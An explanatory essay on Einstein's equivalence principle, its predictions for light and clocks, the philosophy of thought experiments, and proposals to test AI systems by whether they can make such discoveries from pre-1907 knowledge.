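# Einstein's Thought Experiments as Tests of Machine Understanding

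## What was Einstein's happiest thought, and what follows from it?

In the autumn of 1907 Albert Einstein, then a patent clerk in Bern, realised that a person in free fall, moving under gravity alone, does not feel their own weight. He later called this the happiest thought of his life. It led him to the equivalence principle: within a small enough region, no experiment can distinguish a uniform gravitational field from uniform acceleration. The principle started him towards general relativity, the theory of gravity he completed in November 1915.

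The episode is a standard example of a thought experiment, which means imagining a situation and working out what would happen in it to learn something about the real world. In 1907 Einstein saw a new meaning in a fact that physicists had known since Galileo, without any new measurement. Since 2025, artificial intelligence researchers have proposed using discoveries of this kind to test machines, by withholding what came later and seeing whether the machine can make the discovery by itself. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, uses the development of general relativity as a case study of what current systems lack. Judging any such test requires knowing what Einstein thought in 1907 and how much of the final theory that thought already contained.

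### A commission and a problem with gravity

The occasion was a request from the physicist Johannes Stark for an article reviewing the theory of relativity for the journal *Jahrbuch der Radioaktivität und Elektronik*. His letters with Einstein about it date from 25 September to 1 November 1907, according to the notes to the *Kyoto Lecture* in the Einstein Papers, the scholarly edition of Einstein's writings. The journal received the article, Einstein's *On the Relativity Principle and the Conclusions Drawn from It* (1908), on 4 December 1907.

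The theory under review, which Einstein had published in 1905, is now called special relativity. It deals with observers who move at constant velocity relative to one another. The laws of physics are the same for all of them, and they all measure the same speed of light. One consequence is that they disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment.

In the review, Einstein checked whether each branch of physics fitted special relativity, as the historian and philosopher of physics John Norton recounts in his online course *Einstein for Everyone*. Electrodynamics needed no change, mechanics needed new notions of energy, momentum and mass, and thermodynamics fitted in outline. Newton's theory of gravity did not fit, because it says the Sun pulls on the Earth instantaneously, and "instantaneously" has no agreed meaning when observers disagree about which events are simultaneous.

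This looked repairable. Several theories could be written in which the pull travelled at the speed of light, so that a change in the Sun would affect the Earth about eight minutes later. The mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski saw no deep difficulty, but Einstein was troubled that in these theories a body's fall depended on its sideways motion. A ball thrown horizontally would drop slightly less far in a second than a ball simply let go, because energy adds to a body's resistance to acceleration, and in the simplest of these theories the pull did not grow to match. The difference was far too small to detect, and other physicists dismissed it. Norton can only guess why it bothered Einstein so much, but suggests that a hot body, whose atoms move faster, might fall differently from a cold one. *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (Weinstein, 2012) describes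 the same obstacle as a clash with Galileo's law that all bodies fall alike, which Einstein came to suspect was the key to gravity.

### Two recollections of one idea

The only source for what happened next is Einstein's memory, which he recorded in two versions. The earlier is in *Fundamental Ideas and Methods of the Theory of Relativity*, a manuscript he wrote for non-mathematicians in about 1920. He recalled there that his attempts to fit Newton's law of gravitation into relativity had not satisfied him because they needed physical hypotheses with nothing to support them. Then he had the thought that for an observer falling from the roof of a house, there is no gravitational field during the fall, "at least in his immediate vicinity" (in the Einstein Papers' English translation). If the observer lets go of some objects, they stay beside him or drift off at a steady speed, whatever they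 are made of, so he is justified in regarding himself as at rest.

Earlier in *Ideas and Methods*, Einstein traced the idea to a problem in electromagnetism. A current flows in a loop of wire whenever the wire and a magnet move relative to each other. According to the theory he had learned, an electric field drives the current if the magnet moves, but if the wire moves, there is no electric field and some other force drives the current. Einstein found it unbearable that these should be two different processes. He concluded that the existence of the electric field depends on the observer's state of motion, and this helped lead him to special relativity. In 1907 he applied the same reasoning to gravity, concluding that the existence of a gravitational field at a given place also depends on how the observer moves, and that there is no field for a falling observer.

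The second version comes from a talk Einstein gave to students in Kyoto on 14 December 1922. He spoke in German without notes, and the only record is the one his interpreter, the physicist Jun Ishiwara, published in Japanese the following year. In the translation published as Einstein's *How I created the theory of relativity* (1982), he is sitting in a chair at the patent office when the thought strikes him: "If a man falls freely, he would not feel his weight." Scholars have disagreed over the English translations of Ishiwara's text, so *Einstein's Lecture at the University of Kyoto*, in the Einstein Papers, prints the Japanese alongside a new translation.

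The roof comes from the 1920 manuscript and the chair from the 1922 Kyoto notes. The two versions also describe the same physics slightly differently. In the Kyoto notes, the falling man feels no weight because a new gravitational field in his own frame cancels the Earth's, while in the manuscript there is no field near him. Einstein was famous by then and recalling a day at least twelve years earlier, so the colourful details deserve less trust than the core, on which both versions agree. The 1907 article also supports the core, although its section on acceleration and gravity doesn't mention a falling man.

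### Why all bodies fall alike

Newtonian physics uses the word "mass" for two different quantities. Inertial mass is how strongly a body resists acceleration. Gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls on it. Write *m* for the first and *μ* for the second. Newton's second law, F = ma, involves the inertial mass, while the force of gravity near the Earth's surface is the gravitational mass times the field strength *g*. Putting the two together gives

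m a = μ g, and therefore a = (μ / m) g.

If the ratio μ/m is the same for every body, we can choose units that make it 1, and everything falls with the acceleration *g*. A cannonball that weighs a thousand times as much as a pebble also has a thousand times the resistance to acceleration, so the two effects cancel exactly. Nothing in Newton's theory explains why they should. The electric force, by contrast, depends on a body's charge, and the ratio of charge to inertial mass varies from body to body. In a given electric field, an electron accelerates about 1,800 times as much as a proton, in the opposite direction.

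Equal fall therefore has to be tested by measurement. Nobili and Anselmi (2017), in *Relevance of the weak equivalence principle and experiments to test it*, credit both Galileo and Newton with a precision of about one part in a thousand, from comparing pendulums of different materials. The Hungarian physicist Loránd (Roland) Eötvös achieved far greater precision with a torsion balance, a beam hanging from a thin fibre with a different material at each end. His method relies on the Earth's rotation. Gravity pulls on a hanging weight in proportion to its gravitational mass, and a much smaller centrifugal force acts on it in proportion to its inertial mass. The weight hangs along the sum of the two forces. If the ratio of the masses differed between, say, copper and platinum, plumb lines with weights of the two metals would point in slightly different directions, and the mismatch would turn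 the beam.

Eötvös saw no such twist. By 1890 he had established the equality to one part in 20 million, according to *Roland Eotvos* (2020). The editors of the Einstein Papers say this was the most accurate test available when Einstein wrote his review. Between 1906 and 1909, Eötvös used better balances to reach one part in 200 million, though Nobili and Anselmi give a more cautious figure of one part in 100 million. Einstein cared enough about the result that he once proposed his own experiment, calling it an "experimentum crucis", a test that would decide whether the theory was right or wrong.

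The best modern figure comes from MICROSCOPE, a French satellite that flew from April 2016 to October 2018. It carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, of a platinum alloy and a titanium alloy. Both were in free fall around the Earth, and electrodes held them in place relative to each other. If one metal had fallen faster, the electrodes would have had to push harder on it. The result is given as the Eötvös ratio, the difference between the two accelerations divided by their average. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, found (−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵, where the first uncertainty is statistical and the second systematic. This is zero to within a few parts in a million billion. Qin, Chua and colleagues (November 2026), in *Projected Sensitivity of a Differential Torsion Sensor*, still took it as the limit to beat, and calculated that a new kind of torsion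 balance on the ground might reach 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ after 180 days of measurement.

### From falling bodies to all of physics

In the last part of the 1907 article, as printed in the Einstein Papers, Einstein asked whether the principle of relativity might also hold for systems that accelerate relative to each other. He imagined two laboratories, which he called reference systems. The first accelerates steadily in a straight line, far from any mass. The second stands still in a uniform gravitational field, which has the same strength and direction everywhere and gives every loose object an acceleration equal in size and opposite in direction to the first laboratory's. Someone who drops objects sees the same behaviour in both, although in the first the floor catches up with the objects and in the second they fall to the floor. Dropping different objects doesn't reveal which laboratory the person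 is in, because all bodies fall with the same acceleration in the gravitational field.

Einstein then went further. Since experience gave no reason to think the two laboratories differ in any respect, he proposed to assume their "complete physical equivalence", in the words of *The Relativity Principle* in the Einstein Papers. He explained that the assumption was useful because it allowed a gravitational field to be replaced by an acceleration. Physicists had no relativistic theory of gravity, but they could already use special relativity to work out what happens in an accelerating laboratory, and they could now apply those results to gravity.

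The closed box that most readers know came later, in *Relativity*, the popular book Einstein wrote in 1916. He described a man inside a large chest in empty space. "A being" of unspecified kind pulls with constant force on a rope tied to a hook on the lid. The man feels the floor press on his feet, and objects he releases move to the floor, all at the same rate. He concludes that he is in a gravitational field and wonders for a moment why the chest does not fall, until he notices the hook and decides that the chest is hanging from it. Einstein held that the man is not mistaken. The elevator, which has since replaced the chest in most retellings, comes from still later popular accounts.

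Those retellings usually leave out a detail of the chest story that explains what Einstein thought he had gained. Suppose the man hangs a weight from the ceiling by a cord. He thinks the cord is taut because gravity pulls on the weight, so for him the tension measures the weight's gravitational mass. An observer floating outside sees the cord pull the weight along with the accelerating chest, so for that observer the same tension measures its inertial mass. If both descriptions are legitimate, the two masses have to be equal, whereas in Newton's physics their equality was a coincidence.

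Physicists now separate two claims that this reasoning brings together. The weak equivalence principle, which Eötvös and the MICROSCOPE team tested, is that all bodies fall alike, whatever their mass or composition. The Einstein equivalence principle is that all of physics, including light, electricity and the ticking of clocks, works in a small freely falling laboratory just as it would far from any gravity. The second principle includes the first, so if bodies did not fall alike, both would be false, as Nobili and Anselmi point out. But the first does not imply the second, because there could coherently be a world in which every stone falls at the same rate and gravity has no effect on light. In that world, a man in a closed box could find out whether he was accelerating by shining a lamp across it. Einstein conjectured that the stronger principle holds in our world. Philosophers still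 argue over how an imagined box could justify such a broad conjecture, but it had consequences that others could check.

### What follows for light and clocks

Take a cabin 3 metres wide, far from any mass, and let it accelerate upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, the rate at which things fall on Earth. At the moment when the cabin starts to move, a lamp on one wall sends a flash horizontally towards the other. The light covers 3 metres in

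t = 3 m ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s) = 10⁻⁸ seconds.

In that time the cabin rises by

½ g t² = ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres,

and the flash hits the far wall lower than the lamp by the same amount. Judged from inside, the ray has curved downwards. By the equivalence principle it must do so in a cabin standing on the Earth as well, which means that gravity bends light. The drop is less than a third of the width of a proton.

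In Einstein's general formula of 1907, a ray travelling across the field turns through an angle of g/c² per unit of length, where *c* is the speed of light. On Earth this is about 10⁻¹⁶ radians per metre, which gives the same tiny drop. He saw no prospect of measuring the effect, as he wrote in the article's passage on light rays in the Einstein Papers.

The result for clocks is stranger. Einstein's route to it in 1907 went through the relativity of simultaneity, but there is a shorter one. Put one clock on the floor of the accelerating cabin and another at the height *h* above it, and have the lower clock send a flash upwards at every tick. Each flash needs a time of about h/c to arrive. Meanwhile the upper clock has gained a speed of gh/c, so it is running away from the flashes, and they reach it slightly more spread out than they left. This is the Doppler effect, the same that lowers the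 pitch of a receding siren. The fractional stretch is the gain in speed divided by *c*:

(gh/c) ÷ c = gh/c².

An observer at the top therefore finds the lower clock slow by this fraction. In the accelerating cabin one can put that down to motion. In a tower on Earth nothing moves, yet by the equivalence principle the flashes must arrive just as spread out, and since as many arrive as were sent, the only explanation left is that the clocks themselves run at different rates. For a tower of 100 metres the fraction is

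9.8 × 100 ÷ (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴,

so that the clock at the top gains about a third of a microsecond on the one at the bottom in a year.

Atoms can serve as the clocks, because each element emits light at fixed frequencies. Einstein concluded that light from the surface of the Sun should have wavelengths about two parts in a million longer than light from the same element on Earth. Physicists call this the gravitational redshift. According to the editors' notes to *The Relativity Principle* in the Einstein Papers, Robert Pound and Glen Rebka first confirmed it on Earth in 1960, more than half a century after the prediction.

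Einstein derived the bending of light and the slowing of clocks by gravity without a theory of what gravity is or how masses produce it. He needed only special relativity, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, and the bold assumption that a uniform gravitational field is equivalent to uniform acceleration for all of physics.

### Where the equivalence stops

The gravitational field in these arguments is uniform, but no real gravitational field is. The Earth's field points towards the Earth's centre, so its direction changes from place to place, and it weakens with height. Over a large enough region, or a long enough time, someone in a closed cabin can detect these differences.

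Suppose a cabin falls freely near the Earth's surface, with the air pumped out and two balls floating inside, side by side and 10 metres apart. Each ball heads for the centre of the Earth, 6,370 kilometres below, so their paths converge slightly. Nobili and Anselmi give the size of such effects as a fraction of *g*: the separation divided by the radius of the Earth. The balls thus accelerate towards each other at

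9.8 × 10 ÷ 6,370,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ metres per second squared,

and in 10 seconds the gap shrinks by

½ × 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10² ≈ 0.8 millimetres.

If one ball were 10 metres above the other, gravity would pull harder on the lower one, and they would drift apart instead, by about twice as much. In a cabin far out in empty space, neither pair would drift. An observer with a good ruler can therefore tell falling from floating without a window. Physicists call these differences tidal effects, because the Moon raises ocean tides by the same stretching and squeezing.

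Experimenters have to correct for tidal effects. Along the arm of a 15-centimetre torsion balance, the change in the Earth's field produces an effect of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, larger than the violation Eötvös was looking for in his later work. They do this by turning the balance round by 180 degrees. A true difference between the materials would then change sign, while the tidal effect would stay the same.

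This is why the equivalence principle includes the phrase "within a small enough region". With balls 1 metre apart and a fall of 1 second, the drift is a thousand times smaller, less than a micrometre. For any given instrument, the drift is undetectable if the region is small enough and the fall is short enough. Einstein Online's *The elevator, the rocket, and gravity* presents the principle as an approximation that holds for observations in a small region of space and time.

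Restricting the principle to a tiny region does not reduce the distortion relative to the region's size. In the example, the 10-metre gap shrinks by 0.8 millimetres in 10 seconds, or 8 parts in 100,000, and a gap of one centimetre would shrink by the same fraction in that time. Norton, in *What Was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence?*, reports the objection in terms of a falling drop of liquid. Tides distort the drop, and if surface tension is ignored, a small drop is distorted in the same proportion as a large one. Several eminent relativists have concluded that the textbook principle, on which free fall removes gravity in a tiny region, is strictly speaking false. They regard real gravity as the part that no choice of motion can remove.

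Norton argues that the textbook principle was never Einstein's. The textbook version starts from an arbitrary gravitational field and makes it vanish in a tiny region by letting the observer fall. Einstein instead started from empty space without gravity, accelerated the observer, and claimed that the uniform field which then appears is a real gravitational field. His version isn't limited to tiny regions, but it covers only fields of one very special kind. Einstein kept to it for the rest of his life and warned repeatedly against extending it further. In *Relativity* he wrote that no choice of viewpoint could make the Earth's gravitational field disappear as a whole, and in a reply to a critic the same year he called the contrary idea absurd.

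A student or a machine can repeat that "gravity and acceleration are the same" without understanding the equivalence principle. The statement is also wrong for two balls 10 metres apart, because Earth's gravity differs slightly between their positions. A good test of understanding therefore checks whether they know this limit.

### Eight years to the field equations

The 1907 thought gave Einstein one special case, the uniform field. It did not establish what field a star produces or how fields change with time. "It took me eight more years", he said in Kyoto, and he spent part of that time on quantum theory.

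Einstein came back to gravity in 1911, when he realised that astronomers could test the bending of light after all, by photographing stars close to the edge of the Sun during a total solar eclipse and checking whether they appeared out of place. He applied his reasoning of 1907 to the Sun's field, piece by piece along the path of the ray, and predicted a shift of 0.83 seconds of arc (0.87 with modern values for the Sun). Newton's theory gives the same answer if light is treated as a stream of fast particles. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to the Crimea to look for the shift at the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out, and the Russians interned him and took his equipment. Norton counts this as luck for Einstein, because the prediction was wrong by a factor of two.

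By 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time, in which the speed of light varied from place to place and played the role of the gravitational potential. Another thought experiment showed him what the theory was missing. It involves a rapidly rotating disk, measured with short rulers that move with it. Rulers along the rim point in the direction of motion, so they contract, as special relativity requires, and more of them are needed to go round. Rulers along the diameter do not contract, so the circumference is more than π times the diameter, and Euclidean geometry fails. Since rotation is a form of acceleration, and acceleration is akin to gravity, gravity might also have to do with geometry.

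Einstein did not know the mathematics for that. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, found it for him in work on curved spaces by Bernhard Riemann, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita. In 1913 the two published an outline of a new theory in which matter curves spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time that Minkowski had introduced. Grossmann had written down an expression very close to the correct one, but they discarded it because they thought it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They thought this partly because Einstein was sure that space around the Sun must be flat, with curvature only in the time part, and the correct equations do not allow that. He adopted a more complicated set of equations instead and defended it for over two years.

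By the autumn of 1915 he could no longer do so. The theory gave the wrong figure for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, an anomaly that astronomers had known about for decades, and it did not treat rotation in the way he wanted. He went back to the approach that he had dropped and sent the Prussian Academy of Sciences four papers in four weeks, on 4, 11, 18 and 25 November, each correcting or extending the one before. The third accounted for Mercury. The fourth contained the field equations in their final form:

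Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ

Einstein's field equation sets the curvature of spacetime, on the left, equal to the matter and energy present, on the right, multiplied by a constant. It is shorthand for ten separate equations.

These equations doubled the predicted bending of starlight at the edge of the Sun, to about 1.7 seconds of arc. Einstein's reasoning of 1907 and 1911 had accounted for gravity's effect on time, but space near the Sun is also curved, which adds an equal amount of bending. Nobody could have found this by thinking about a small cabin, where the curvature is too slight to matter. British astronomers confirmed the larger value at the eclipse of 1919.

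So the falling man contributed less than is often claimed. Imagining him convinced Einstein that the equality of the two masses was no accident, and gave him a way to calculate some first effects. Curved spacetime, the mathematics to describe it and the law by which matter produces it all came later, with help and after serious mistakes. Einstein was also driven by the hope that relativity would extend to all accelerated motion, which did not come true in the way he intended. Norton reports a growing consensus that the finished theory makes no such extension in any interesting sense.

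### Language models and knowledge cutoffs

This history has been printed many times, which makes it awkward to use as a test of language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. Engineers train it on enormous quantities of text. The network predicts the next piece, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After many billions of such steps, the network can produce fluent text. Developers usually train it further, with examples of good answers and rewards for correct results, so that it answers questions and reasons in steps. Its knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text the developers meant to include in training. The training text of a model with a cutoff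 in 2026 includes Einstein's papers and many explanations of the elevator. With a cutoff at the end of 1906, it could include Newton, Maxwell and Eötvös's measurements of 1890, but not Einstein's thought about a man falling from a roof.

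## How can a thought experiment teach anyone something about the world?

In 1907 Einstein predicted, without making any measurements, that clocks run slower lower in a gravitational field, and physicists later confirmed it. Scientists normally learn about nature by setting up an experiment and watching what happens, but someone who only imagines the experiment doesn't observe nature at all. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton remarks that, taken at face value, learning about the world this way would be "epistemic magic", and asks where the knowledge comes from.

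The older answers were extreme. The physicist Pierre Duhem dismissed thought experiments as bogus, because nobody had carried them out and often nobody could. The historian Alexandre Koyré thought their logic so compelling that they could take the place of real experiments. According to Nersessian's *Why Do Thought Experiments Work?* (1991), most philosophers now reject both views. They still disagree about what should replace them, and they argue mostly over an example nearly three centuries older than Einstein's.

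### Galileo's tied stones

Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo asked his readers to imagine dropping a heavy stone and a light stone joined by a very thin string. The pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall faster. But the light stone is slower and should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should also fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone, which is a contradiction. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, calls this arguably the most beautiful thought experiment ever devised, and thinks it is then obvious that everything falls at the same speed.

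Three assumptions produce the contradiction:

- Heavier bodies fall faster.
- The pair weighs as much as the two stones together.
- When a faster and a slower body are joined, the pair falls at a speed between theirs.

Galileo wanted his readers to give up the claim that heavier bodies fall faster. An Aristotelian could instead give up the claim about joined bodies, and say that two stones joined by a string are one heavy body with no slower part to hold it back. The logic in *Two New Sciences* does not rule out this reply. *Parts of Falling Objects* (2020), which restates the argument in the formal theory of parts and wholes, has to add a principle that Galileo never stated.

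If the Aristotelian still accepts that joined bodies fall at a speed between their separate speeds, a simpler version of the argument shows that weight makes no difference among bodies of the same material. Two identical bricks fall side by side at the same speed. When they are tied together, neither slows the other, so the pair falls at that speed too, although it weighs twice as much. The same is true of three bricks or a thousand.

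To conclude that *all* bodies fall alike, one needs a further premise, which the story hides: that speed of fall depends on weight alone. Imagine a world where the material matters too, so that in a vacuum lead falls with 1.2 times the acceleration of wood. Gravitational mass, in units that make it equal to inertial mass for wood, is then 1.2 times the inertial mass for lead. Tie lead with an inertial mass of 3 kilograms to wood with an inertial mass of 1 kilogram. The acceleration of the pair, as a multiple of the wood's, is the total gravitational mass divided by the total inertial mass:

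(3 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.0) ÷ (3 + 1) = 1.15.

The pair falls faster than the wood and slower than the lead, without contradiction. Nobody can rule out such a world by reasoning alone. Physicists know ours is different because Eötvös and his successors compared different materials and found no such difference.

Galileo seems to have been more careful than some of his admirers. In Nersessian's account, he specified that the two stones were of the same material, and he used a separate argument for different materials. He took the density of air as 1, of wood as 600, of water as 800 and of lead as 10,000. In water, wood loses more than its whole weight and floats, while lead loses only 8 per cent. In air, wood loses a six-hundredth of its weight and lead a ten-thousandth. The thinner the medium, the smaller the difference between materials, and Galileo "came to the opinion" that with no medium at all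 every material would fall at the same speed. He was extrapolating from things people had seen. El Skaf (2018), in *The function and limit of Galileo's falling bodies thought experiment*, complains that philosophers have ignored this history and so misrepresented the purpose of the tied stones.

### Is there anything in it besides argument?

Norton gives the simplest answer to the puzzle. He holds that pure thought can only transform what a person already knows, and that argument, deductive or inductive, is the only reliable way he knows of to do that. He concludes that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form. He claims that anyone can rewrite a thought experiment as a plain argument that justifies the conclusion just as well. He also claims that a person who performs a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, usually with some premises unspoken, though he admits that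 this second claim is partly a matter for psychologists.

Einstein's rotating disk can be rewritten as an argument with two premises. In Euclidean geometry, a circle's circumference is π times its diameter, and rulers on the disk contract along the rim but not along the radius. The measured circumference is therefore more than π times the diameter, so the geometry is not Euclidean. The argument does not require anyone to picture a disk. Norton has rewritten many thought experiments this way and knows of none that cannot be.

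Norton's best evidence comes from thought experiments that contradict each other. In 1919 Joseph Petzold wrote to Einstein with a rival picture, in which the disk is a nest of thin rings. Each ring moves along its own circumference and shrinks only in that direction, so the circumference should come out at *less* than π times the diameter. Petzold's picture is as vivid as Einstein's. Treating both as arguments means looking for a false premise, and Norton finds one in Petzold's, which assumes that a rigid ring can start to spin and stay rigid. In fact, the contraction would shatter it. Norton also describes an impossible machine that is easy to picture, in which a motor turns a generator that powers the motor, and a shiny brass meter shows electricity left over. So being able to visualise something is not by itself a reason to believe it.

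Brown objects that even if every thought experiment could be rewritten as an argument, this would not prove Norton's claim about what people do when they perform one. Someone could replace every judgement of which of two people is bigger with a count of their molecules and always get the same answer, but people judge size by looking. Nersessian adds that the argument becomes evident only after someone has performed the thought experiment. These objections count against Norton's claim about psychology, but not his claim about justification.

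*Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) also disputes that claim, arguing that by Norton's own empiricist standards, a thought experiment's logical form cannot justify it in any deep sense.

Brown thinks that some thought experiments give people direct insight into laws of nature. He takes laws to be relations between abstract properties, outside space and time, and thinks the mind can perceive them, much as the logician Kurt Gödel believed that mathematicians perceive sets. His main evidence is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies, which led physicists from Aristotle's theory to a better one without new data. The better theory is not a truth of logic, because it is logically possible for red things to fall faster than blue ones. Galileo's argument would not rule that out, since tying two red things together does not make anything redder. Brown concludes that physicists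 learned something about nature that did not come from experience.

The lead and wood example above weakens this case, because Galileo's conclusion needed measurement only where it went beyond a single material. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, notes that empirically minded people would find an a priori proof of an empirical law very doubtful. Norton objects that people can tell when to distrust their eyes, for instance in dim light, but not when to distrust their perception of laws. If two people "see" opposite laws, he argues, nothing in Brown's account settles who is right. Brown accepts that the burden of proof is on him.

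### Concepts, expectations and models

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, offered a less mysterious answer in 1964. He argued that a thought experiment shows scientists that they cannot apply their existing concepts consistently, so they learn about their own concepts first. Galileo, for example, forced Aristotelians to separate average speed from speed at an instant. Finding such an inconsistency requires no new data. Norton agrees that thought experiments can expose inconsistencies but points out that plain argument can too. Bertrand Russell showed by argument alone that not every property defines a set, and mathematicians had to rebuild set theory.

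The philosopher Tamar Gendler goes further in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), arguing that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. The Aristotelian has several logically consistent ways out of Galileo's contradiction. He could say, for instance, that the speed of the pair depends on how tightly the string binds the stones. Someone who imagines the scene and considers what she would expect to see rejects this at once, because she cannot believe that a bit of string matters so much. Norton asks why anyone should trust that expectation. If it rests on experience, he can add it to the argument as a premise, and if it doesn't, it isn't evidence. This is a good reply about justification, but in making it Norton concedes that she may have needed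 to imagine the scene to find the premise.

The physicist Ernst Mach had already described where such premises come from. He thought people pick up "instinctive knowledge" from experience without putting it into words. One of his favourite examples came from Simon Stevin, who imagined a chain lying over a frictionless double slope, with one side steeper than the other. Few people can say whether it will slide. Stevin then imagined joining the chain's ends with more links hanging underneath. If this closed chain slid, it would slide for ever, and everyone knows that doesn't happen. The hanging part pulls equally on both sides, so the original chain must balance without it.

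Nersessian turned this kind of idea into a proposal about how the mind works. On her account, a reader of a thought experiment builds a mental model that preserves the spatial, temporal and causal relations of the scene, then runs it, using general knowledge of how things behave to get from one state to the next. The results bear on the real world because the model draws on experience of it. One advantage of a model is that it can replace a chain of deductions. If a person is told that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to the right of it, and has that layout in mind, they can tell directly that the fork is to the left of the knife. *Thought Experiments*, a related account, treats a scenario as possible if the thinker builds a consistent model of it and as impossible if no consistent model can exist.

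Norton considers this the most promising rival, but argues that it fits within his own account. On his view, the layout of the cutlery is a template with three slots, and a template that reliably gives true results is a logic in his broad sense. The remaining dispute is about what happens in the head, and Nersessian acknowledged that testing her hypothesis would take a better understanding of how people run mental simulations.

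### The elevator, premise by premise

Einstein's two laboratories, one accelerating through empty space and the other at rest in a uniform gravitational field, make a harder test for all these accounts. Written out, the argument runs:

1. In a uniform gravitational field, all bodies fall with the same acceleration. (Measurement.)
2. In a laboratory that accelerates steadily far from any mass, all released bodies approach the floor with the same acceleration. (Mechanics.)
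3. If the two accelerations are equal, no mechanical experiment can tell the laboratories apart. (From 1 and 2, with Newton's laws.)
4. No experiment of any kind can tell them apart.
5. In the accelerating laboratory, light bends and clocks at different heights run at different rates. (Special relativity.)
6. In the gravitational field, light bends and clocks at different heights run at different rates. (From 4 and 5.)

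Even if no mechanical experiment can tell the laboratories apart, it does not follow that no experiment of any kind can. If gravity pulled on stones but did not affect light, an observer could use a lamp to tell the laboratories apart.

Running a mental model cannot settle how light behaves, because someone who imagines the laboratory at rest and switches on the lamp will picture the ray doing whatever they already believe light does. The story may even hide this problem. It uses falling objects to represent all of physics, and a reader who pictures a man in a closed chest with only objects to drop easily forgets about lamps. Norton warns that storytelling conventions give thought experimenters great latitude in choosing which processes are typical and which they can ignore.

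Einstein acknowledged that he was making an assumption, and he had several reasons for it. No known fact contradicted it, and it gave him his only way to calculate certain effects of gravity. It also explained the puzzling equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Philosophers use the term abduction for reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In *Relativity*, Einstein stressed that the man in the chest can regard himself as at rest only because gravity gives all bodies the same acceleration.

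Einstein also had a precedent. Physicists had long known that mechanical experiments cannot reveal steady motion, and in 1905 he had extended this principle to electricity and light with great success. In 1907 he made the same extension for uniform acceleration. The precedent was encouraging but did not prove that the new step was right. Later measurements of light and clocks vindicated it.

### What a machine that works in text would need

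Norton observes that thought experiments reach most people as "words on paper", and that readers are convinced by following the words. If he is right, a machine that works in text needs only good premises and sound inference. But it will have difficulty with premises that nobody writes down. Norton counts tacit knowledge as a premise, and a language model can have what Mach called instinctive knowledge only as far as people's writing reflects it.

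If Nersessian is right, the machine also needs some form of simulation. It would have to represent the cabin, the lamp and the floor in a way that lets it change one of them and work out what happens to the others. AI researchers call such a representation a world model. Nersessian doubted that the debate over whether mental models resemble images mattered for thought experiments, so the representation need not be a picture. A network trained on text might form one while learning to predict words, but experiments are needed to tell whether a given network has done so.

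Gendler's account is harder to apply to a machine. Her thinker asks what she would expect if she encountered the situation herself, but a model trained only on text has never seen a stone fall. It can produce the expectations of people who have. That is enough if only the content of an expectation matters, but not if its justification depends on having had the experience. Brown's account doesn't tell an engineer what to build, because he does not explain how anyone, human or machine, comes to perceive a law of nature.

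On any of these accounts, a machine that concluded "no mechanical experiment can tell them apart" would still have to propose something its premises do not imply, and then work out which observations could prove it wrong.

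## Who proposed Einstein's discoveries as a test for machines, and what are the rules?

Most tests of AI systems consist of questions whose answers the examiners already know, so a system can score well without proposing anything new. In early 2025 several people suggested instead testing machines on discoveries like Einstein's, an approach now called an Einstein test. The idea began as little more than a remark in an interview, and its written rules came later.

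### From a question to a date

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the test. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts protein structures. His goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. In January 2025, he said such a system should invent hypotheses as well as prove existing ones (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). He asked whether it could have come up with relativity in Einstein's day "with the information that he had". He thought the AI systems of early 2025 were far from it.

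In the same month, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed a procedure for answering the question in *The Einstein Test*. They wanted an early sign that a machine might become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than humans in every domain. Their test cases are ideas that changed human affairs and had not appeared anywhere in the human record before. They exclude penicillin, which they attribute to chance, and the periodic table, which they attribute to exhaustive search. They also keep to physics and mathematics, where experts can check whether a machine that took a different route reached the same result.

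Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reached a similar idea from his own schooling. He had been a straight-A student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent anything that was not already in a book. He wrote the essay *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025 in response to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers". He argued that existing tests reward right answers to known questions, while a breakthrough requires asking a question that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. In a postscript, he suggested giving a model the topic of a recent discovery it could not know about and seeing whether it asked the right questions.

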